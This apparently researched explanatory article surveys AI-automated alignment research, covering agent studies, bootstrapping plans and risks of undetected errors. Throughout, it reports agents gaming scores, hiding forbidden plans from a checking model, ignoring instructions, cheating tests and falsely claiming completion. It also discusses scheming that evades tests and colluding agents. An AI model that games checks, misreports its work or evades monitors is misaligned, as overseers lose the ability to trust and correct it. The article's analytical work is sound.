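The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Some retrained a model from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Others worked out hidden answers from changes in their score, or found patterns in the data that let them ignore the weak teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found new ones.

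Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on maths and programming problems that the agents had not worked on. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The other worked on maths but failed on code because it relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were much worse on code.

The gains did not carry over to Anthropic's production models. The researchers adapted one of the better methods, which had scored 0.78 on the original task, to train Claude Sonnet 4 on similar data. The result improved by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect they did a poor job of extracting the model's own opinions, since they tried only one simple way of asking. They may be right, but until somebody makes the method work at full scale, the 0.97 is evidence only that agents can solve a small, well-defined problem.

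### Ten alignment failures

A larger study followed in August 2026, first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. A later version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), dropped "reliably" and limited the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure.

The ten behaviors were flattery, deception, power seeking, making things up, hiding uncertainty, social bias, revealing private information, gaming a proxy, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and helping with disguised harmful requests. For each one, Chen and colleagues chose a small open model (two to seven billion parameters) with plenty of room to improve, three to five tests for the agents to work on, and another test to keep back. People did most of their work at this stage, including reading about 25 examples and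 25 model answers from each test to check that it measured the right thing.

Four AI agents surveyed earlier research, and then five agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.8, proposed fixes. Each of the five wrote a short paper describing its method before seeing any results, so that it could not change the explanation later. Another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test questions or imitating a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the result and posted it where all five agents could read it. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped rising.

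The score was the fraction of the gap that a method closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. A method that raised a model from 60% to 90% on a test would have closed three quarters of the gap. The researchers combined the fractions using a geometric mean, which for three tests means multiplying the three fractions and taking the cube root. This meant an agent could not do well by fixing one test and neglecting another. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on the third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%.

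The agents improved the scores on all ten failures. Their best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad*. The best method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. These unseen tests were reasonably different from the ones the agents worked on. For instance, the agents working on hidden instructions practised on text, while the unseen test used a model that was operating software. When the agents had only one test to work on, the improvement did not generalise.

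Chen and colleagues then applied the chosen methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger, and the gains on the hidden tests held up. In Petri audits, models trained with the methods behaved better than untrained ones in almost every comparison, at both sizes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so Claude models proposed the fixes, checked the code and graded the behaviour. The hidden tests are useful partly because most came from other researchers.

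The fixes for all ten failures made the model worse at following detailed instructions, by between 9.5 and 12 percentage points for five of them. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged this ability, general knowledge or maths, but their tests were small, so a model could lose around ten points without failing. They acknowledge that the tests rule out a collapse but do not show that abilities are unchanged. A company might reject a fix for deception that made its product about ten points worse at following instructions.

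### Against 28 human researchers

To see how people would do, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety (2.5 years on average). All had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. The team turned each idea into code and tested it the same way as the agents' methods.

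The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on general abilities. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. The paper's appendix gives 82% for the agents' best method.

Chen and colleagues do not call this a direct comparison. The people submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents could fix their mistakes and try again. The agents' figure was also the best from about 150 methods, and because the results were noisy, the best one was partly luck.

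The two best ideas for reducing deception, one from a human researcher and one from an AI agent, show how much repeated testing mattered. The target model could correctly name the capital of Australia, but would name the wrong city if a user offered it a tip for saying what he wanted to hear. Both the researcher and the agent proposed training the model to give the same answer with or without such pressure. The agent also used pairs of passages that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so that the model would learn to correct false statements without contradicting everything. The researcher included examples in which the user was right, to avoid the same problem. The ideas were similar enough that a few rounds of testing might have brought the researcher's score much closer to the agent's.

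The researchers also compared 30 runs in which agents started from a human idea with 30 in which they didn't, and performance was about the same. This suggests that current agents may not need an expert's suggestion to start on this type of problem. But the agents without one had still read a survey of human research, and people had chosen the failures and the tests. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the team paid its human researchers $150 an hour, so Chen and colleagues propose that people build the tests, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

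After the runs, Claude Opus 4.8 read the agents' work, including their written reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). In most of the 39, agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In a few, they built training data that imitated a test or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that checked their code. Only one of these attempts reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became the method that the researchers reported. The rate includes only cheating that another copy of the same model noticed, and the researchers say their agents were not trying very hard to hide it.

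In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with around 2,400 examples, brought the model's score in a Petri audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. That is close for so little data. But Sonnet 5 used the same audit to choose its data, and the audit covered only the ten failures, while Anthropic's usual training has to prepare a model for everything its customers might do. The experiment also did not test whether the improvement would last through the heavy training on other tasks that commercial models get.

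### Two rejected papers

At about the same time, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), a team based mainly at Princeton University, gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, a much less clearly defined task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, they had agents work on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the characters that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to build a detector that warns when the data a model meets in use no longer resemble its training data. Because the papers were not public, the agents could not look up the answers.

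Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the AI model, and time on graphics processors for its experiments. It had to produce a paper good enough for the conference, and the original authors then graded it on a scale from 1 to 6. They rejected both, giving the first a 2 and the second a 1.

The agents did the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and needed help with only one software bug. Nine of the eleven team members who answered a question about this beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in errors it could not fix. The original authors also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own.

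The agents ran into trouble when a hypothesis failed. The agent working on the detector tried six approaches, rejected them all within fourteen hours based on small tests, and never changed direction in the remaining 110 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts. The other agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

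The agents could consult an AI reviewer whenever they liked. It never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. But it listed the serious objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A more lenient reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited it in their final reports. AI criticism has this weakness when no human decides which objections matter.

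Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, meaning faked or misleading results. The agents gave up their more exciting claims when the evidence went against them. But by the end they had ignored several plain instructions, including the conference's nine-page limit, which would have been enough to get both papers rejected without review.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also already answered the same questions in their own way. The team acknowledges that some of its leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. To check whether the software around the model had caused the mistakes, the team repeated the detector task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. That agent found better data but made many of the same mistakes, and it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, before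 it had properly tested its best idea.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. It gave 39 papers written by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, an average score of 5.45. Human papers rejected by another leading conference averaged 5.34, and accepted ones averaged 5.59. Those averages differ by only a quarter of a point, so the score barely separates good human papers from bad ones. The scores also appear to come from the same lenient reviewing tool that misled the agents in the Princeton study, so the experts who had spent months on the two questions are probably better judges.

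### Why the same model did so well and so badly

Claude Opus 4.8 beat experienced researchers in one study and failed badly in the other, so the difference must lie mostly in the tasks and how people set them up. In the study of ten failures, people had already turned a vague aim, such as making a model less deceptive, into a number. The agents could find out within an hour or so whether an idea had raised that number before trying another. In the Princeton study, the agents had to decide what would count as an answer. An agent told by a reviewer that its data are unconvincing still has to judge whether to run one more experiment or discard the week's work.

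The successful agents could also rely heavily on already published methods. On flattery, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own unflattering answers, which built on earlier research. On power seeking, 95% used another standard technique. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that an AI judge considered novel, the resulting method did much better than the usual one in audits for power seeking but worse in audits for flattery. Refining known methods is a large part of ordinary research and well worth automating, but it is less useful for a problem on which nobody has made much progress.

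Part of the difference may come from how the teams organised the work. In the study of ten failures, each attempt started afresh, with notes on what had already worked, and five agents could learn from one another. The Princeton agents each worked on a single project for days and gradually lost track of their instructions. Breaking an open question into shorter attempts might therefore help, though somebody would still have to judge them.

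Fast scores will also be harder to get for some of the most serious failures. Chen and colleagues point out that a new or rare failure has no test, and that other failures may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days. If each trial took a week, five agents working in parallel would need 30 weeks to run 150 trials, and the developer might have released another model by then.

A score can also rise without the model becoming safer. Cotton-Barratt expects AI to automate running experiments before it automates conceptual research, the theoretical work of deciding what alignment should mean and how to recognise it. He groups designing tests with conceptual research. He also thinks people might get better at training aligned models than at measuring how aligned they are. In that case, a developer who relied on the best available score could end up with a worse model than one who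 relied on her best guess about how to train it. People who want to hand alignment research over to AI will therefore need either much better tests or another way to judge work that tests can't score.

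## Handing alignment research from one generation of AI to the next

AI companies hope to get much of that judgement from AI as well. They plan to use each generation of AI to align the next, more capable one, which people in the field call bootstrapping. A typical version has five steps:

1. Developers train an AI that does research about as well as a human expert, and test it until they trust it enough to help.
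2. Many copies of it look for ways to align a somewhat more capable successor, and people check as much of the work as they can.
3. Developers train the successor with the best of these methods.
4. People and AI systems combine all the evidence into an overall safety assessment, a single estimate of how likely the successor is to be safe.
5. If the estimate is high enough, the developers put the successor to work on the generation after it. If not, they go back to the research.

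A mistake in the assessment could be much more dangerous than a mistake in one experiment. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) points out that in most fields, later research usually exposes missed errors. With bootstrapping, an over-optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone found the error.

### From Leike's proposal to the plans of 2026

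Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, proposed this approach in 2022. He borrowed the idea of a "minimal viable product", the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. For alignment, this meant an AI aligned just well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. He thought people might not be able to find a complete solution by themselves. The first AI would not need access to the open internet, and it would not have to tell people everything it knew, as long as it sometimes told them something useful.

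A year later, OpenAI made this its policy. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. Its goal was to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, run it on a vast scale and use it to align superintelligence in stages.

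To align that first researcher, the team would train it with help from other AI systems on tasks that people find hard to judge. The team would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them.

The team lasted less than a year. Leike and Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote at the time that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He moved to Anthropic, where his new team has worked on much the same problem.

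In 2023 OpenAI's goal was an automated alignment researcher, but it now plans to build a more general one that will also make AI more capable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets a goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says that such a system could also work on safety and alignment. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, and says nobody can assume that alignment will keep pace.

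People still do a lot of the work. Over the previous six months, researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote was high-level planning.

Anthropic describes a similar future in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), though it says that this kind of self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable. If it does arrive, each version of Claude could be built by the version before, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). According to *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's piece, the company thinks the hardest parts to automate are alignment and research taste, which is the ability to tell which problems are worth working on. This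 is a difficulty for the plan, which needs AI to be good at both. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear self-improving AI, while some people hope it will produce a breakthrough in alignment.

### Why start with a weaker AI

The philosopher Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that if people could align a superintelligence unaided, they should also be able to do it by bootstrapping, which means first aligning a weaker AI and then using its help. His reason is that an AI that matches the best human researchers should be no harder to align than a superintelligence. People might also manage to align the weaker AI even if they could not align a superintelligence on their own.

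The argument leaves out that the weaker AI might speed up AI progress in general. Leike acknowledged that an AI able to do alignment research could probably do this, because the daily work of alignment research is so similar to that of other AI research. He thought companies would automate AI research anyway, so an alignment project would not change the overall pace. If he is wrong, building the weaker AI first could use up some of the time it was meant to save.

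Leike also thought that recognising a promising idea is easier than having one, so people could pick the best of a hundred suggestions from an AI even if they couldn't have thought of any of them themselves. Suppose a paper takes a researcher 100 hours to write and one hour to judge. If an AI wrote such papers instantly, a researcher who judged them all would get through research 100 times as fast.

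Leike hoped for much more than that. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he talked of automated researchers doing thousands of years' worth of work every week. Someone working 40 hours a week could then spend at most 2.4 minutes checking each year's worth of research, and 100 people could spend only four hours on it between them. At that pace, people would have to take most of the research on trust or delay it until they could check it.

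Computing power could also make up for a shortage of people. Leike said his field had far more ideas than researchers to pursue them, and a company can buy computers much faster than it can train experts. The agents that worked on ten alignment failures in 2026 already cost a small fraction of a human researcher's hourly pay, though people had set up the problems for them.

Carlsmith's main reason for urgency is that capability research may speed itself up, since better AI helps companies build better AI. If safety work still has to wait for people, it will fall further behind with each round. Using AI for safety work too would at least give it a chance to keep up. For example, AIs that did safety research ten times as fast as people would do five years of human work in six months.

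### Who aligns the aligner?

The obvious objection is that this is circular, because people who do not know how to align AI cannot align the one that would do the research. And if an AI has to be extremely capable to do useful alignment research, aligning it may be about as hard as aligning a superintelligence, in which case developers would have two hard problems instead of one.

Supporters reply that the first AI can be fairly weak and its job fairly narrow. A car engine has a similar problem, because it must burn fuel to move its pistons but can't burn fuel until they move. A small electric motor moves them first. Similarly, existing methods might be good enough to align a modest research assistant, and people could check most of its work. Trust would then grow in small steps, since each generation would have to judge a successor only slightly more capable than itself.

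Joshua Clymer, a researcher at Redwood Research, sketched how one generation of AI might align the next. Developers train an AI to imitate an expert who has three months to work on a problem. Many copies of that AI then build and test one that imitates the same expert working for six months, and so on up to decades. Clymer compares alignment to a ball in a bowl. If each new generation knocks the ball only slightly, it rolls back to the middle, because the AI systems notice the error and repair it. A hard enough knock would send the ball over the edge. Clymer does not know whether alignment behaves like this.

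Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the sketch left out the main difficulty. He imagined a foundation in 2020 that expected human-level AI around 2050 and gave prizes to reassuring essays. An AI trained on the foundation's judgements would learn to be reassuring, and would not help the foundation discover that it was wrong. Later generations of AI would start from the same mistake.

Clymer answered that developers should train AI on tasks with known answers, and then teach it how careful people change their minds in response to new evidence, rather than what those people currently believe. This is better than training on opinions, but it works only if good reasoning about checkable questions carries over to questions nobody can check. Another critic argued that a large job does not always divide into smaller ones, so ten people with three months each may not be able to do what one person could do in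 six.

They came closest to agreeing on the danger of scheming, which means strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Suppose a test shows that the three-month AI is planning to behave well until it gets to build its successor. The developers can train it until it passes the test, but they may only have taught it to hide the plan better. Clymer accepted that keeping the early generations from scheming is most of what people still have to solve. He thought they could do it by experiment, for instance by training against one detection method and checking the result with another. The small-steps reply does make the circular problem smaller, because people would need to align one AI of about their own ability, which is easier than aligning a superintelligence. But nobody has yet shown how to be sure that they have succeeded.

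### Ten steps in a row

Small steps can still add up to a large risk. If each step independently succeeds with probability *p*, then *n* steps all succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. Ten steps that are each 95% reliable would all succeed about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Nobody has measured how reliable a real step would be, but a few made-up cases show how much the assumptions matter.

| Risk of failure | Chance that all ten steps succeed |
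|---|---|
| 5% at every step | 60% |
| 1% at every step | 90% |
| 5% at the first step, then half as much at each later one | 90% |
| 5% at the first step, then one percentage point more at each later one | 37% |
| 4% that a shared flaw ruins every step, plus a separate 1% at each step | 87% |

Supporters hope the risk will fall with each handoff, because each generation should be better at research than the last. If the risk halves each time, nearly all the danger is in the first few handoffs, however many follow. That would be a reason to spend most of the available time on the first AI. Pessimists expect the risk to rise, because each generation will also be harder to test.

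A shared flaw improves the odds in that example because each step is still about 95% reliable, but the failures mostly happen together, so fewer chains contain a failure. If the flaw shows up at the first step, the developers can find it while the AI is too weak to do much harm. But some flaws might stay hidden until late. For example, a test for scheming might work well until an AI is clever enough to recognise it. Nine generations could then pass honestly, making everybody more confident, and the tenth could pass by cheating. A flaw shared by several checks is also dangerous, because they can all miss the same thing.

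Smaller steps are safer only if the risk at each step falls faster than the size of the step, which is roughly what Clymer's bowl would imply. Suppose the developers cover the same ground in 20 steps, each half as big. If that halves the risk at each step to 2.5%, the chance of getting through all of them is still about 60%. If it cuts the risk to a quarter, or 1.25%, the chance rises to 78%.

A developer who catches four out of every five failed steps, and repeats them until they succeed, cuts a 5% risk of failure at each step to about 1%. This brings the chance that the whole chain succeeds back up to around 90%. But repeating steps takes time, and a company racing its competitors may not want to redo one that took six months.

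### Clymer's conditions for letting go

At some point people would stop making much difference to the process. Clymer describes an AI company whose agents complete 10,000 research tasks a day, each worth four hours of human work. A person who approved all of them in an eight-hour day would have less than three seconds for each, too little to tell whether the agents were faking their results. In Clymer's terms, the company has "passed the buck" once AI does most of its research and human oversight has little effect on safety, even if a person still has to approve the work.

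Carlsmith stresses that people could use AI researchers as good as the best human ones without handing the research over completely. People could let the AI work without waiting for approval, read the results as they came in, and intervene when they saw a problem. They might still contribute something even if the AI were better at research than they were.

Clymer thinks handing the work to AI can be the safer choice if the AI is more capable and more trustworthy than the people it replaces. It must be more capable at everything the job requires, including judgement and caution as well as engineering. Being trustworthy here means that it will go on behaving as safely as it appears to in tests. An AI could do better than human overseers, who can leak secrets, make mistakes or get tired of false alarms.

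He expects capability to be fairly easy to check. A company can talk to the AI, compare its work with employees' work for several months, and give it long tests. For example, developers could leave all AI safety research from 2024 out of its training data and see whether it makes the same discoveries.

Trust is harder, and Clymer suggests several arguments a company could combine. It might show that the AI is not faking good behaviour and will look after its own alignment as it works. It might have the agents watch one another, so that several would have to misbehave at about the same time to do serious damage. Clymer notes that dictators hated by nearly everyone can stay in power for years because their opponents find it hard to act together. Before handing over, a company might also have AI agents study the decision under close human supervision until more research was unlikely to change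 the answer. Or it could reward agents for reporting one another, perhaps with money they could spend later.

These arguments work best if the agents go wrong independently, and copies of one model may not. The attack on Hugging Face is a discouraging precedent, because most of the agents on the message board joined in. Clymer would train agents differently from one another and restrict how they communicate, which might have helped in that case. But companies like to run many copies of their best model, and a varied group would probably include weaker models.

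Clymer's test is also relative. An AI passes if it would be safer than the people, and Clymer does not try to estimate how safe either would be. If human oversight of a very fast AI project is hopeless, an AI that is only slightly better would pass. A company that met both conditions would have a good reason to prefer AI overseers, but it might have a stronger reason to slow down.

### Where the AI labour would go

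All this assumes that companies will use AI to do alignment research. Critics point out that companies already assign most of their human researchers to making AI more capable. A company that doesn't assign most of its staff to alignment may not assign most of its AI to it either. When it has an AI as good as its researchers, its nearest rival may be only months behind, so it can still cite competition as a reason to hurry.

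Companies might say that today's systems are not yet dangerous enough to justify the switch, and that they will change their priorities when that changes. The history of Superalignment makes this harder to believe, since Leike complained about a lack of computing power within a year of the promise. Anthropic's transfer of staff to safety work in November is evidence that companies will switch, but it came late and from only one company.

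OpenAI reports that by mid-August, the AI agents its research staff use were doing 3.1 days of work for each day of human work, up from less than one before June. It sorts this work by stage, such as designing, building or running experiments, but doesn't say how much of it was about alignment.

OpenAI also reports that it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, a group of training projects used 59% less computing power for Astra-class models, but other models used about 85% of what this freed. OpenAI concludes that spare computing power will naturally be put to other uses. Alignment researchers would therefore get it only if somebody deliberately gave it to them.

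Alignment may not need most of the labour, though. If a company always gives it 5%, and its AI researchers become ten times as productive, the company gets ten times as much done in both alignment and capability research. Alignment could even gain more, because capability research depends more on huge training runs, which even clever researchers need. On the other hand, alignment is harder to measure than capability, which a company can judge by what customers will pay for, and the company is less likely to get a second try if an alignment experiment fails. Whether 5% is enough depends on how quickly alignment gets harder, which nobody knows.

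Companies could also rely on the method before anyone has tested it properly. They are proposing to use an untried technique on a problem of unknown difficulty, and failure would matter most at the last step. New problems tend to appear when a machine is put to a new use. For example, the French engineer Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered wagon in 1769 and is said to have crashed it into a wall. Earlier steam engines pumped water and stayed in place, so their makers had never needed to think about brakes.

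A company could rehearse this handoff by having one fairly weak AI align another and letting people who already know the second AI's faults judge the result. Superalignment planned a similar test of its methods on deliberately misaligned models. The rehearsal would show whether the procedure works for weak AIs, but not what new problems a superintelligence would bring.

Defenders of the plan can reply, perhaps rightly, that if careful companies don't do this, careless ones will build superintelligence by worse methods. Critics answer that a company with this view should say openly that the plan is dangerous and that it would rather everyone slowed down, because rivals and governments are less likely to agree to wait if they think the problem is under control. OpenAI has partly done this by admitting that it does not know how to reach the end safely.

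### Comparing the alternatives

The other options have serious problems too. Suppose that aligning a superintelligence would take one person 1,000 years, that 100 researchers can share the work evenly, and that companies will be able to build a superintelligence in three years. These figures are invented, but they let us compare the options on the same terms.

Without AI, the researchers finish after ten years, which is seven years too late. Finishing in time would take more than three times as many researchers, and the field is young and has few people to train newcomers. Human research would be enough if the problem were much easier than this, or if superintelligence were much further off. Carlsmith thinks it unwise to count on either, and researchers can't do much about how hard the problem is.

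Suppose the researchers use AI only for narrow tasks with results they can check, such as running experiments or proving theorems. If AI does half of the work in almost no time, they finish in five years. To finish in three, they would have to hand over 70% of the work. Much of the work outside these narrow tasks is conceptual research, which people cannot check with an experiment or a proof. Limiting AI to narrow tasks is safer than full bootstrapping, because an AI that does short, well-defined tasks may not need long-term goals or much knowledge of its own situation, and without them it has less reason to scheme. Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating research with checkable results. He also thinks it would help with everything else, by producing better ways to detect scheming and to check the work of other AI systems.

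A pause would give the researchers the time they lack, which is seven years without AI or two if AI does half the work. But it would need the kind of joint, verifiable agreement that Anthropic called for in June. A pause that lasted until people understood alignment would also have no fixed end. Somebody would have to decide when people understood it well enough. That person would face much the same judgement as a company making an overall safety assessment, but would be under less pressure to hurry.

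A long pause might also give people time to improve their own abilities. The most ambitious version is to copy a human brain into a computer, where it could think faster and would start out with human values. Carlsmith supports careful work on such ideas, but he expects most of them to need a substantial slowdown in AI.

With bootstrapping, AI might do nine tenths of the work, and the researchers would finish in a year without any pause. But they would then depend on every step of the chain. If each of ten steps is 95% reliable, there is a 40% chance that at least one has failed. The researchers could spend the remaining two years checking the work, if their employers let them. Carlsmith thinks extra time would be extremely valuable even with good AI researchers, because trying to do years of alignment work while AI is rapidly improving itself is very dangerous.

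The options therefore work better together. Researchers could begin with narrow tasks, where people can tell whether the AI has done well, and widen them as methods of checking improve. A two-year pause would be much easier to negotiate than a seven-year one, and the best time for it might be when AI first matches human researchers, so that copies of that AI could work on alignment while nobody built anything stronger. Even then, the conceptual work would probably come last, and people would have to decide whether to believe the results.

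## How AI-run alignment research could be wrong without anyone noticing

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that an AI company's research agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong report that its next model is safe, even if the agents had no hidden aims. They argue that the company would then deploy a misaligned AI, believing it was safe. They set aside the case where scheming agents sabotage the research, and the case where the research fails openly, since the company would then know it had no solution and could wait.

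### Tasks that people judge badly

Some research tasks have a clear test of success. Experts agree on whether a proof is valid, and anyone can run a program to see if it works. Fuzzy tasks have no clear test, and sensible experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Hardly anyone could write exact rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, but people recognise buses reliably, so they can train an AI to do it by marking its answers. On hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically flawed, so people who marked the answers would teach the AI their own mistakes.

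Alignment research involves many such tasks. Suppose a model answers honestly in 98% of cases on an honesty test. A researcher has to decide what this means for a stronger model that will run a company's computers for months. She can't put the stronger model somewhere it could do serious harm and see what happens. She also has to combine this result with many others into one estimate of the risk, and decide which questions to study next. Researchers who make AI more capable, by contrast, can mostly rely on benchmarks.

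Even routine jobs require judgement. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour must choose which behaviour to look for, invent a situation and decide whether an odd reply counts. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to make the biggest judgements at first, such as whether the tests cover enough. Later, agents would invent new measures and write the safety assessments themselves, and people would read their reports, much as a funding body reads reports on its grants. A flaw in one of the agents' measures would affect all later research that relied on it.

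Scientists have often judged such questions badly. In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect it in 1887, and Einstein's special theory of relativity made it unnecessary in 1905. Physicists corrected their mistake because they could test their ideas, which is harder to do in psychology. A large team that repeated 100 published psychology experiments reported in 2015 that only 36% of the repeats gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals.

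### Why an AI's mistakes may be harder to catch

People would also make mistakes on these tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues think reviewers may miss more of an AI's mistakes, partly because developers train AI to win reviewers' approval.

Suppose 100 papers contain 20 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and a reviewer catches 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. She finds 20 and misses 20. The developers then train the AI on her verdicts, and this removes each kind of error in proportion to how often she catches it. The next 100 papers contain two obvious errors and 18 subtle ones, half as many errors as before. She finds about four and misses about 16. The number she finds has fallen by about 80%, but the number she misses has fallen by only about 20%, so she is likely to trust the papers too much. Human researchers also learn to please reviewers, but they don't get thousands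 of rounds of practice as the AI does in training.

An AI may also make mistakes that a reviewer would not think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested could identify the test from the name. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this. An agent could also give the test away through its writing style, which few reviewers would check, because models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from slight clues.

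Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, because they have the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from the same data and rewards. Using more copies as reviewers, as in the August 2026 study of ten alignment failures, does not solve this problem.

Agents also produce far more work than human researchers, and reviewers in a hurry tend to accept an automated system's output. A safety assessment based on 5,000 papers has many more hidden connections than one based on 50. Finally, an AI might rely on concepts that people don't have, or on rules of thumb drawn from more data than anyone could read, and reviewers could not find errors in an argument they couldn't follow.

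Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect this problem but do not measure it. Nobody seems to have compared how many errors remain in AI-written and human-written alignment research after careful review. Current models do show some warning signs. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt writes that, in his experience, AI systems exaggerate what they have done and play down problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks. People caught all these examples, and many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but the examples don't show how many other errors everybody missed.

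### Ten papers and one assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is right. Suppose researchers start with even odds that a new model is safe, and ten papers each double those odds. After the tenth paper, the odds are 1,024 to 1, and the chance that the model is unsafe has fallen from 50% to about 0.1%.

This calculation treats the papers as independent. But they might all assume, for example, that an AI assistant behaves like a character it learned from human writing. Suppose that after reading all ten papers, the researchers still see a 10% chance that this assumption is false. If it is false, the papers show nothing and the risk is still 50%. The overall risk is therefore

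0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.1% ≈ 5%.

This is about 50 times the first estimate, and the researchers did not have to misread a single paper to get it wrong.

Ten more papers of the same kind would lower the first estimate to about one in a million, but the true figure would stay at 5%. The researchers would reduce the risk much more by testing the assumption itself. If they could cut the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the risk would fall to about 0.6%.

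Banks made a similar mistake with mortgages before 2008. Their models were based on years when house prices had mostly risen, so they underestimated how many borrowers would default at the same time. Many individual loans were about as risky as the banks thought, but a bundle of them was much riskier.

Researchers can list the assumptions behind each result and draw a diagram of which results depend on which. Safety engineers already do something like this. But the diagram can include only connections that somebody has noticed, and checking the papers in pairs would not find them all. For instance, if you toss two coins and record how each lands and whether they match, knowing one of these three facts doesn't help you predict either of the others, but any two determine the third. Connections can also appear later. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every paper that had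 ruled this out could fail at once.

An AI could choose a few key papers, which would make the evidence easier to combine. But people would then have to trust its choice, and choosing papers is another fuzzy task that is hard to supervise.

Some people reply that researchers would know that AI-written papers contain errors and would give them less weight. This would protect a cautious team that starts out undecided, at 50% risk. If each paper raised the odds of safety by only 10% instead of doubling them, ten papers would leave a risk of about 28%, which no sensible company would call safe. The main harm from unreliable research would then be wasted work, because people might learn no more from millions of papers than from a few thousand good ones. But people who give new evidence little weight mostly keep their earlier beliefs, so an executive who was already 99% sure that the model was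 safe would still want to release it.

### Judging research without a second try

As Bowkis and colleagues warn, a company that wrongly judges an AI to be safe may not get a second try. This depends on how capable the AI is. When AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, the companies found out and added new safeguards, so they got a second try. They might not get one with an AI that could hide what it was doing or resist correction. Nobody knows how capable an AI would have to be to do that, so a company could not tell in advance which assessment it had to get right the first time.

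Leike's hopes for bootstrapping rest partly on the idea that judging work is usually easier than producing it. *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) gives many examples. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play, and customers can compare two phones without being able to build one. Leike also applies this idea to research. A paper for the AI conference NeurIPS might take 1,000 hours to write, while its reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. When two of the conference's committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time, and more often about the best ones.

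That agreement is less impressive than it sounds. NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of submissions, so two committees that picked papers at random would agree on about 62% of them (0.25² + 0.75²). Committees can also agree and be wrong, because two that share a blind spot will both accept the same flawed paper.

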